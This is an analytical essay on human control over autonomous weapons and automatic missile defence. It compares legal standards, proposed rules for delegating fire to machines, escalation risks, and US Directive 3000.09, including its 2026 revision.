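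A nuclear launch would kill far more people than anyone could consider individually. If dignity requires individual consideration, no launch against a populated area could satisfy it, whoever gave the order. Sparrow makes a similar point about weapons of mass destruction, because with them it is an accident which civilians die. The argument therefore applies strongly to launch, but much of it is an objection to nuclear weapons themselves. When a human makes the decision, somebody judges in the actual circumstances whether there is a good enough reason to kill these people. With a dead hand, nobody would make that judgment at the time of the launch.

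### Refusing an order

Soldiers have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, whereas a computer will normally carry out any order that arrives with the right codes. A leader who wants to commit a crime usually needs many people to cooperate, so replacing people with software leaves fewer who might refuse. The Cove, discussing officers who have 90 seconds to approve an AI-recommended strike, reminds them that they "can say no."

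Soldiers following orders have carried out many atrocities, which weakens the argument that a human in the decision might refuse to attack. Software could also be made to refuse some attacks. Australian researchers have proposed "minimally-just autonomy", in which a weapon learns to avoid protected objects and people who signal surrender. Such a weapon might spare a hospital more reliably than a frightened soldier would. But it could refuse only the kinds of attack its designers had thought of, and whoever controlled the software could remove the restriction.

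The chance to refuse an unlawful order matters little for missile interception, because an order to shoot down an incoming missile is hardly ever unlawful. An order to shoot down an airliner usually would be, but a crew can refuse it on those grounds only if they know the aircraft is an airliner. Nobody on the *Vincennes* knew that the aircraft they shot down was one.

Refusal matters much more if a president orders a nuclear attack without provocation. In 2017, General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said that he would tell the President if an order was illegal. He is a better example than Petrov, who judged a warning and had no launch order to refuse. The officers below Hyten would have less information for judging the order, because launch crews check the codes and nobody tells them the reasons for it. Keeping people in the launch chain preserves some chance of refusal, but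 the chance would be greater if more of them knew why they were being asked to fire.

### What the law asks of an interception

International humanitarian law also covers defensive fire. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, whether in offence or defence, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Attacks*. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) found that legal scholars had hardly discussed automatic missile defence systems like Patriot and Iron Dome in nearly 25 years of use.

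**Distinction** requires forces to direct attacks only at military objectives. An incoming missile is clearly one, and an airliner on an ordinary flight is not, so following the rule mainly depends on identifying the target correctly. A mistake is not automatically a violation, because the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) examines this rule, which is in Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol. It matters for interception because falling debris can harm civilians. In March 2026, debris from an intercepted ballistic missile killed two people and injured three in Abu Dhabi (Pavithran, *UAE*). That October, debris from another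 interception injured one person in southern Saudi Arabia (Xinhua, *1 injured, property damaged by ballistic missile debris*, 2026).

An interception that saves a crowded district would normally pass the test easily. It is like Simpson and Müller's example of a dam, which could burst and flood the villagers below but makes them less likely to drown overall. The people under an interception are likewise usually the people it protects. Passengers on a foreign airliner crossing the same sky face a new risk and may get no protection in return, which is a further reason to keep such flights out of the area.

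The proportionality test does not fit missile defence well, however. Richemond-Barak points out that the law of war usually protects the other side's civilians, not a state's own, and that saving a town's residents is not obviously a military advantage. A very narrow reading of the test could count the people killed by debris and ignore those saved by the interception. Bar-Gill and Blum (2019) warn that applying proportionality too strictly could sometimes discourage states from investing in defences and leave civilians worse off. Richemond-Barak would treat missile defence systems as civil defence.

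**Precautions in attack** require forces to do what is feasible to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target proves to be civilian. Very little is feasible in the last 12 seconds before a launch, so forces have to take most precautions earlier. An army can test its IFF, load every code its allies use, get the civil flight schedule, close the airspace, and place its batteries so that debris is likely to fall on empty land. Iron Dome takes this kind of precaution when it does not intercept a rocket heading for a field. The duty to call off an attack also requires a way to stop it. Patriot can abort an interceptor in flight, but this helps only if someone learns in time that the target is an airliner.

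The same rules apply to a nuclear launch. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of war, but it could not decide whether this held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. A strike meant to kill a city's population would violate the rule of distinction, while a strike on remote silos might not. Someone would still have to weigh the expected fallout from a silo strike against its military advantage, which depends on what the enemy has already fired and what it still has. A president who chooses a response before any attack cannot make this assessment with much confidence.

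### Whether each attack needs its own decision

Legal duties fall on people rather than weapons, but lawyers disagree about when those people have to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell require a human to make a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Mark Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they release the weapon. In his view, commanders who use it in unsuitable conditions are responsible for what it does. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* describes a similar disagreement between Roff and Moyes, who want deliberate judgement over each engagement, and Ekelhof, who finds that control is spread across the whole targeting process.

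The Protocol does not explicitly require a human to approve each shot. It places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so who bears them depends on what counts as one attack. The captain who switched on the automatic mode decided on the attack if ten minutes of defence against a salvo is a single attack, but not if each interception is a separate one.

The broader reading is reasonable for a ship defending one sector for a few minutes. It is much less reasonable for a drone that searches a region all day, because the person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, when, or where, as A News explains. Governments at the United Nations still disagree about whether existing law is enough for such weapons.

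### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control began as a political demand, without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one. They argue that a person's presence is not enough, since an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They propose two conditions, adapted from philosophical work on free will and moral responsibility.

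*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. It should fire when those reasons support firing, and it would have held fire if they had not. A good record does not prove tracking. In one of their examples, a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs was detecting snow in the background, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that same person responsible for it. Tracing fails if the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. Something like this may have happened with Patriot in 2003, when the Army taught crews to trust a system whose criteria were too broad for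 the airspace around them.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject Asaro's rule. They also think Roorda is too confident in existing procedures, because a commander may be unable to judge the software's reliability, its resistance to hacking and its behaviour near civilians all at once. Their theory allows designers to change the surroundings as well as the machine. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists could have its own lane, and friendly aircraft could have a corridor that an air-defence battery never fires into.

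It is often unclear whose reasons the system should track. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow a person's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail the more distant ones. Patriot followed its criteria for an object that flew like an anti-radiation missile, but doing so defeated the purpose of protecting coalition forces. A system can also meet both conditions and still do terrible things. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon against civilians has it under control in this sense.

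### The rival standards

The Cove compares the official wordings of several Western armed forces. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) adds the phrase that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses.

| Who uses it | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | How much judgement is appropriate, and whether it can all come beforehand |
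| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight"; wider doctrine also refers to meaningful human control | Whether the overseer must be able to stop each attack |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | What the responsible person must know or be able to do |
| 42 states, in a joint statement of September 2025 | "Meaningful human control" | How much time and understanding make control meaningful |
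| UN expert group | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Which contexts need more control |

The American wording is easy to satisfy on paper, because a military can decide for itself that very little human judgement is appropriate. "Meaningful" suggests that a token button-press is not enough, but it also sets no minimum. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity even in the philosophical accounts. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* argues that the literature lacks a scoring method with a pass mark for comparing systems and testing them against the law.

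Hepworth and colleagues have a different objection, which is that meaningful human control assumes people will micromanage fairly simple machines. They prefer "meaningful human command", in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, then leaves the execution to the machine, as with a trusted subordinate. This describes quite well how a captain uses an automatic defence. But a human subordinate can notice that an order no longer makes sense, and Hepworth and colleagues give mixed answers on whether machines can meet several of the principles behind this style of command.

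### One interception under each standard

In a hypothetical case, a destroyer is under attack from cruise missiles. For ten minutes, the captain lets the Aegis combat system fire by itself at anything that approaches from the north-east, below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. Airliners fly far higher, and friendly aircraft have orders to stay out of the sector. An officer watches the display and can block further launches. A missile appears, and the ship fires 12 seconds later.

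The system tracks the captain's reasons fairly well, because it would have ignored an airliner at cruising height or a slow helicopter. But it would have fired at a friendly jet that strayed into the sector low and fast, so control depends on keeping the sector clear. The tracing condition is also met if the captain has trained with this mode, knows about that weakness and expects to answer for the result. This arrangement probably meets the American and NATO standards, and also the British one if the officer watching has a real chance to step in. It does not meet Asaro's rule, read strictly, because nobody decided to attack this particular missile, though that matters less when nobody is aboard.

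Now suppose the ship is in semi-automatic mode, and the officer has four seconds to approve each shot. The display shows only the word "missile", and nobody has told the officer that the criteria also fit a friendly jet flying low and fast. This formally satisfies Asaro's rule because a human approves each shot. But the officer cannot notice a mistake and does not understand the system, so this arrangement does worse than the automatic one on both tracking and tracing.

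Automatic nuclear launch would fail the tracking condition even if the president understood the machine perfectly. A president might have good reason to wait if the attack came from one rogue commander, or if the enemy had just offered to stop. A machine that matches an attack to a list of prepared scenarios can respond only to the reasons those scenarios take into account. A president who has only a computer's estimate has much the same problem.

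## Proposed rules for drawing the line, tested on cases in between

Nobody can work through tracking and tracing, or estimate an action threshold, while a missile is seconds away. Commanders need rules that somebody wrote down beforehand. Five candidates come up often in policy and debate:

1. The defence rule: a machine may fire by itself to stop an attack, but not to carry one out.
2. The object rule: a machine may fire by itself at objects, but not at people.
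3. The time rule: a machine may fire by itself only when a person would be too slow to prevent the harm.
4. The bounded-error rule: a machine may fire by itself only when a mistake would do limited harm and could not start or widen a war.
5. The exclusion rule: a machine may fire by itself only in places and during periods from which people can exclude civilians.

The object and exclusion rules already describe most current practice. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person watching. The legal reason for these limits is that whoever activates such a weapon has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would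 be lawful, which is possible only if the targets keep the same legal status until the weapon fires. A missile's status doesn't change, but a soldier may surrender, and a van that carried ammunition in the morning may carry a family in the afternoon.

The defence rule resembles the American exemption for the local defence of ships and bases. The bounded-error rule is a rough version of the threshold formula, because it forbids delegation wherever a false alarm could do enormous harm.

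The table applies each rule to the same cases, in which the weapon is assumed to have passed its tests. "Yes" means the rule would let the weapon fire without a person approving the engagement.

| Case | Defence | Objects | Time | Bounded error | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship on the open sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear launch on warning | No | No | Yes | No | No |
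| Interceptor fired from orbit at a rocket just after launch | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Crewed aircraft approaching a ship | Unclear | No | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Shooting down drones over a city | Yes | Yes | Against a swarm | Yes, with short-range weapons | No |
| Counter-fire at the launcher | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Strike on missiles about to be fired | No | No | Yes | No | Sometimes |
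| Interceptor that another state could mistake for an attack | Yes | Yes | Depends on the warning | No | Yes |

The time rule fails in the nuclear row, since a president has only minutes to decide. The other four rules separate the two extremes correctly and differ only on the cases in between.

### A rocket just after launch

Interceptors in orbit would try to hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are burning and before it has released its warheads and decoys. So far they are prototypes. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports that the Space Force wants a demonstration in orbit by 2028, with a decision on production to follow if they prove effective and affordable.

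These interceptors would have to launch extremely early. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that sensors would detect a solid-fuel missile about 30 seconds after launch and would have tracked it well enough to aim an interceptor by 45 seconds. For a liquid-fuel missile, the figures are 45 and 65 seconds. To arrive in time, an interceptor has to launch at about that moment, without waiting for a check on whether the rocket is an intercontinental missile, something smaller or a deliberate fake. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) also considers a system that fires after 15 seconds, which would need a breakthrough in sensors. It warns that such a system might attack peaceful space launches or sounding rockets, the type of research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995.

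The time rule permits automatic fire here, and so does the object rule if the rocket isn't carrying astronauts. The defence rule can't be applied, because it depends on whether the launch is an attack, and nobody knows that yet. Rockets put satellites into orbit hundreds of times a year, and no country has ever attacked another with an intercontinental missile, so in peacetime, before any other evidence comes in, a launch is much more likely to be harmless than an attack.

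Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued that automatic interception, for example of an incoming hypersonic missile, carries little risk because it happens in space, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. That argument does not apply to the boost phase, when the rocket is still over or near the country that launched it. The APS report notes that stopping a North Korean missile could mean firing several interceptors, perhaps dozens, over China. Their final stages, and any interceptors that missed, would come down in China or Russia. A hit may not destroy the warhead, and Physics Today's *APS study points to severe limits on boost-phase missile defense* quotes an earlier study's warning that live nuclear, chemical or biological munitions could then fall on populated areas short of the target. The bounded-error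 and exclusion rules therefore both forbid automatic fire in this phase.

Under these rules, a person who takes 30 seconds to decide may miss the only chance to stop the missile before it releases its warheads. The defence would still have another chance, because a warhead from North Korea coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and ground-based interceptors can try to hit it then. However, they have succeeded in only 11 of 20 tests since 1999, and none of those tests included a salvo. A president who had strong evidence of a coming attack might accept a narrow exception, such as automatic interception over one launch area for one day, after checking that nobody had announced a space launch there. A person would then at least have judged the circumstances, although a test launch that day could still look like an attack.

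### Crewed aircraft and city drones

The object rule depends on what counts as an object. The ICRC's list of typical targets includes warships, which have crews. If a crewed warship is an object, so is a fighter, and a machine may shoot it down with the pilot inside. The table uses the stricter reading, in which an object has nobody aboard, because otherwise the rule protects hardly anyone except people on foot.

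An aircraft usually leaves more time than a missile does. A jet flying at 250 metres per second, detected 100 kilometres away, takes nearly seven minutes to reach the ship. If it flies only 50 metres above the water, a radar 20 metres up detects it at about 48 kilometres, which still leaves three minutes. The time rule would therefore rarely allow automatic fire at the aircraft itself. A captain could also set the machine to fire only at missiles the aircraft releases. These are harder to stop because they are smaller and faster, and one that gets through can hit the ship, as happened to the *Stark*. But a missile homing in on the ship is almost certainly an attack, while the pilot of an approaching aircraft may not intend one.

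The exclusion rule gives the wrong answer in a city. Nobody can empty a city before shooting at the drones above it, and the people whom falling debris might hit are mostly the same people the drones might kill. If drones fly at 40 metres per second and the defenders detect them at 4 kilometres, an operator has 100 seconds to respond. That is enough time for a phone call about one drone, but it leaves only two seconds per drone if there are 50. Defense One (2021) reported that General John Murray, then head of the US Army Futures Command, doubted that any human could keep up with a swarm.

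The choice of weapon also matters. A laser or short-range gun that can reach only nearby drones limits the harm a mistake can do, whereas a missile that flies 30 kilometres over a city could hit an ambulance helicopter.

Two cases suggest that identifying drones and deciding who may act can be harder than reacting quickly. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, recount that drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not determine their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. A month later, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. An automatic mode might have saved them, or it might have shot down the friendly drone, which would have been a much smaller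 loss.

Every rule except perhaps the time rule forbids sending drones over a city to hunt for enemy fighters without human approval. Human approval does not guarantee accuracy, though. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

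### Firing at the launcher

Some radars can trace a shell or rocket to its launch point, and a computer can then aim return fire there. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that systems which do this automatically blur the line between defence and offence. Counter-fire can only prevent later shells, although the army using it will call it defence. It does nothing about the shells already in the air, just as a nuclear launch does nothing about incoming warheads.

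The time rule does not help here, because it does not specify what a person would be too slow to do. A person is too slow to stop the first shell, but return fire cannot stop it either. A person may also be too slow to hit the launcher before its crew drives away. If that counts, the rule permits automatic fire into a place that no one has looked at. The launcher has a crew and may be next to a school. It may also be across a border, where return fire could widen the war.

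A strike on missiles that are about to be fired is more dangerous still, because there is no attack yet. A sensor might show crews fuelling a missile or driving launchers out of their garages, which they also do in exercises. Supporters of such a strike can call it defence in a broad sense, and if the missiles will be gone in five minutes, the time rule favours letting the machine decide. The exclusion rule might also permit the strike if the missiles are in an empty desert. Only a strict defence rule, the object rule (because the strike would endanger the crews) and the bounded-error rule clearly forbid it. If the missiles are nuclear, a mistaken strike could start a nuclear war, which is the kind of error the bounded-error rule is meant to prevent.

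### An interceptor that looks like an attack

The American interceptors in Alaska accelerate to about 7.2 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of an intercontinental missile. They can't reliably tell warheads from decoys, so according to the APS report, the plan is to fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. Three North Korean missiles with a few decoys each could therefore set off dozens of launches from Alaska within minutes. Russian radar crews would see large rockets rising from an American base, some of which might be heading roughly towards Russia. How Russia would interpret this is uncertain, but in 1995 a single research rocket set off an alert that reached the Russian president.

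The defence, object and exclusion rules all permit automatic launch here, since the interceptors are defensive, hit unmanned objects and do so above the atmosphere. The time rule forbids it only because the warheads take 20 to 30 minutes to arrive, which gives people time to approve the launch and phone Moscow. A missile fired from nearby would not leave that time, so the time rule would permit automatic launch too. Only the bounded-error rule would then still require a person, because it is the only rule that depends on what a third country might think.

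### Faster weapons and the time rule

Under the time rule, the enemy controls how often delegation is allowed, even though the rule seems to make it a last resort. The rule permits delegation whenever *T*, the time between detecting a threat and the last moment when firing would still work, is less than *H*, the time a person needs to check and approve. Training and better displays can reduce *H* a little, but faster missiles, missiles that are harder to detect, and larger salvos can reduce *T* far more. Each side then hands more decisions to machines without ever breaking the rule, and because machines react faster, the other side has even less time.

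Boost-phase defence shows how this would work. Russia's Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds. If an interceptor leaves orbit 45 seconds after launch and travels at 4 kilometres per second, it can reach a missile up to 564 kilometres away before the engines stop. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, the reach falls to 444 kilometres, and because the number of interceptors needed grows roughly with the inverse square of their reach, the defender needs about 60 per cent more of them. According to Stein and colleagues, the physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds. Against those, the same 30 seconds would cut the reach from 220 to 100 kilometres and require nearly five times as many interceptors, so one country could make human approval unaffordable for another by changing its missiles' engines.

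Officials have felt this pressure for at least a decade. In March 2016 Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would delegate authority only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he also worried about a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", as Altmann and Sauer report, and conceded that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. A state could feel this pressure even if its rival had no such machines. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, argues that the effect on stability probably depends at least as much on what a state believes the technology can do as on what it can do.

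General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, described something similar in September 2026. He said its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more and more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, object that this doesn't settle who sets the level of automation. An adversary who learned what triggers the change could use a feint to push the United States into automatic mode. They want rules written and rehearsed in advance, and offer Israel's automatic air-raid warnings as a model. The advice is sound, but the Israeli model supports it less than they suggest, because a false siren sends people to a shelter for ten minutes, while a false interception might destroy another country's rocket.

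The objection to the time rule has limits. Building faster defensive guns to stop faster missiles wastes money and leaves less time to notice a friendly aircraft, but it does not by itself make war more likely, because the guns threaten only the missiles. The danger comes when people use the same reasoning for counter-fire, pre-emptive strikes and retaliation. The time rule can't distinguish these from missile defence because it depends only on how fast a decision has to be.

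### Escalation between automated forces

Altmann and Sauer imagine a crisis in which two countries keep swarms of armed drones close to each other. The software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and its designers may have programmed it to fire rather than lose the drones. One swarm makes a sudden turn, or a sensor registers the glint of the sun as a rocket flame. The other swarm attacks, the first responds, and by the time an officer looks at the screen, the swarms are fighting a battle that neither government ordered. Nobody could have tested for this beforehand, because neither side has the other's software.

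There is no clear military example of such a runaway exchange, so the evidence comes from markets. In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million on Amazon. One seller noticed before anyone bought the book. In the stock market's flash crash of 2010, automatic "circuit breakers" suspended trading before the losses spread further. No authority can impose a similar pause on two armies, as a stock exchange can on all its traders.

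In a simple model of an exchange of fire, each shot by one side sets off *r* automatic shots by the other, and each of those sets off *s* shots in return, so every full round multiplies the firing by *rs*. If *r* is 1.5 and *s* is 0.6, *rs* is 0.9, and a single stray shot leads on average to about 10 shots from the side that fired it before the exchange stops. If *s* rises to 0.8, *rs* is 1.2, and the firing grows until somebody stops it or the ammunition runs out. Real forces would not behave so regularly, but the model shows why interception differs from counter-fire. An interceptor that hits only a missile in the air normally triggers no automatic fire from the other side, so the chain ends there, whereas counter-fire is a new attack that can trigger more.

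Automation speeds up an exchange most when human decisions take up a large share of the time. Two swarms 500 metres apart could meet in ten seconds, so a minute of human thought would take six times as long as the approach. Land-based nuclear missiles take half an hour to arrive whether a person or a machine orders the launch. However, a machine that ordered retaliation within a second would still remove the chance to discover a false alarm first.

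Some people expect autonomous systems to make escalation less likely because machines keep soldiers out of danger, an argument set out in The Forge, the Australian Defence College's publication. A government that has lost 20 drones may find it easier to do nothing than one that has lost 20 pilots. Altmann and Sauer think that keeping soldiers out of danger also makes it easier to start a fight. Both effects are plausible, but the first helps only if people can stop the machines before one hits something with people in it.

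### Buying time and limiting the response

A commander feels less pressure to fire first if waiting risks smaller losses. Someone who would lose 80 of 100 drones in a surprise attack has a strong reason to let them react automatically. With concrete shelters and several scattered bases, the loss might be 10, and an officer could take a minute to find out what happened. Secure submarines likewise let a president wait. A radar aircraft overhead can give a ship minutes instead of seconds to respond. These measures cost money and don't help much against a missile that is already close, but they give governments a way out of the race, which the time rule does not. The rule could require governments to try such measures first, so that "too slow" would mean too slow even after reasonable efforts to gain time.

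Limits on automatic response work more directly. A country could allow its software to intercept incoming weapons but never fire at launchers, confine it to its own side of a line, or require it to stop after a set number of shots until a person renews its permission. In the model above, if one side never automatically returns fire, its multiplier is zero and the chain ends whatever the other side does. A country can therefore break the chain without a treaty, although it may take more losses until a person decides how to respond.

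Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement between the leading powers to keep their swarms apart and to forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They doubt that any capable state would accept the loss of military power. That seems too pessimistic about nuclear weapons, since every nuclear-armed state would gain from a ban on autonomous attacks against its own missiles. Checking compliance would be hard, however, because an autonomous drone can look identical to a remotely controlled one.

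A hotline is too slow to stop a fight between swarms, but once a limit has stopped the firing, two governments can use it to try to convince each other that nobody ordered the fight. If there is time, a government can also use one before an interceptor launch to warn a third country that might misread it. The Norwegian notice of 1995 failed because it did not reach the people watching the radar, and any such message could fail the same way.

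### Combining the rules

Only the bounded-error rule gives a defensible answer in every row of the table, but it is too vague to use alone. Nearly any shot could in theory start a war, so the rule's "could not" has to mean something like "very probably would not", and somebody has to judge that. The judgment also changes with events. Mistakenly shooting down a foreign patrol aircraft causes a diplomatic dispute in a quiet year but could cause a war during a standoff.

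Requiring all five rules at once would be simple, but it would forbid automatic defence against a drone swarm over a city. A better combination keeps the useful part of each:

- The machine fires only at something already on its way towards people or property it is defending, with nobody aboard.
- A person would be too slow, even after reasonable efforts to gain time.
- A mistake would do limited harm and very probably would not start or widen a war.
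- People keep civilians out of the area where they can. Where they can't, firing has to leave those civilians at less risk than holding fire would.

This combination permits automatic defence against the missile at sea and against the swarm over a city, if the defenders use short-range weapons. It requires a person in all the remaining rows. It also mostly settles the dispute over what counts as defence under the defence rule, because neither a launcher nor a missile in its garage is heading toward a target.

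The conditions have to cover everything the weapon might hit, not only what its operators mean to hit. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have met all four conditions if the target had been the missile they took it for. But Patriot's criteria also matched landing aircraft, so a commander who asked what else the battery might shoot down would have found that it failed the first and third conditions. The ICRC's demand that users assess all possible strikes in advance would also require them to ask what else the weapon might hit.

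The combination will sometimes be wrong. A ship would hold fire on a crewed bomber coming in low until somebody approved, and an orbital interceptor would hold fire on a real nuclear missile during the few minutes when it could have reached it. The ship can usually still shoot at the weapons the bomber releases. The orbital case is harder to decide, because one warhead that got through could kill more people than all the accidents in the history of air defence. But satellites are launched every week, and an interceptor that fires without approval would have to treat each launch as a possible attack for as long as it stayed in orbit, when one misclassification would be enough to destroy another country's rocket.

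## United States rules and the dispute with Anthropic over missile defence

American policy already treats missile defence as a special case. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, exempts some defensive weapons from its strictest review, for reasons similar to the defence, object and time rules. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. By then the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic over the limits a supplier may put on the use of its AI, and both sides had used incoming missiles as a test case.

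### What the directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can come before the engagement, so nobody has to approve each shot. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the text, and several pages explain how to get an autonomous weapon approved.

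The directive is a Pentagon policy signed by a deputy secretary. The Pentagon can rewrite it without the consent of Congress, but a 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change.

It does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. It probably does not cover a program that only gives an officer a list of targets, however much the officer relies on the list.

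The directive's testing rules are demanding for the weapons it does cover. Testers have to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. Software changes made after the first operational tests need further tests to show that safety features still work. Quick reprogramming is a sensible answer to an enemy who keeps changing decoys, but each fix requires more testing. The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the department to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and specifies that this does not mean never engaging targets. Officials therefore have to weigh the harm of a mistaken shot against the harm of holding fire, much as in the threshold formula, but they do not have to write the numbers down.

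Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

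At the first review, they check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, tests must have shown that the weapon works under realistic conditions, and someone must be ready to monitor changes in its surroundings. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, targets or missions, the process starts again.

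The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the rule on human judgment or the testing section, so those should still apply. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict these rules are in practice because, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

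### The exemption for defensive weapons

Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons, because an operator picks the targets. The second is autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The third is supervised weapons that protect drones on operations. The fourth, which is the important one for missile defence, is supervised weapons that fire at "materiel targets" in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations, vehicles, ships or aircraft with people in them.

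These weapons are exempt only from the senior review. They still have to allow for human judgment, pass their tests and comply with the law of war. The drawback of the exemption is that a supervised battery defending a base, as Patriot might, would not need a new senior review even if its airspace filled up with friendly aircraft. Someone at a lower level would have to notice the change and ask for more testing.

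It is much less clear whether the exemption covers automatic missile defence for the whole country.

| Condition | Phalanx defending its own ship | Automatic defence of the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| An operator can end the engagement in time | Yes, with the manual override | Depends on the interceptor and the time left |
| The target is materiel | Yes, for a missile | Yes, for a missile |
| The defence is local | Yes | Hard to argue |
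| The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Yes | Often |
| The weapon protects an installation or a crewed platform | Yes | Yes for a military base, doubtful for a city |

The directive defines neither "local" nor "installation". The more natural reading is that the exemption covers a battery guarding a particular base, even if its data comes from a national network, but does not cover a system meant to protect the whole population. The best argument for extending the exemption to nationwide defence is that it allows "networked defense", in which the weapon is not at the installation it protects. The United States has bases all over the country, so a lawyer could describe Golden Dome as the networked defence of all of them, but then "local" would exclude almost nothing.

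Interceptors in orbit fit the exemption worst, because they would hit a rocket thousands of kilometres from the people they protect. The exemption also covers only attempted attacks, and these interceptors might fire before anyone knew whether the launch was an attack.

If Golden Dome fell outside the exemption, the Pentagon could still automate it, but would have to put the automatic mode through the two senior reviews or get a waiver. If a person selected each target, the system would count as semi-autonomous and would need no senior review. Two reviews are a modest requirement given what a mistaken interception over another country could lead to.

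"Materiel" is as unclear as "object" in the object rule. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary for a definition and does not itself specify whether a fighter jet with a pilot inside counts as materiel.

### New orders in 2026

In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon announced that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", KJZZ reported. That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts.

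The targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reported came in April. It describes future systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them. If "actions" means attacks on targets the software has chosen, the weapon is autonomous under the directive and would normally need the senior review unless it was defending a base or a ship. If it means only proposals to an officer, the directive may not apply. The Pentagon has not published the doctrine, so outsiders cannot tell which is meant.

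On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The drafters of the update must reconcile the memorandum's instruction that agencies remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" with its requirement for reliable, controllable AI that has passed rigorous tests. The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to drop the human-judgment rule or the senior review, but a drafter could treat either as an unnecessary barrier, or widen the missile defence exemption to cover the whole country.

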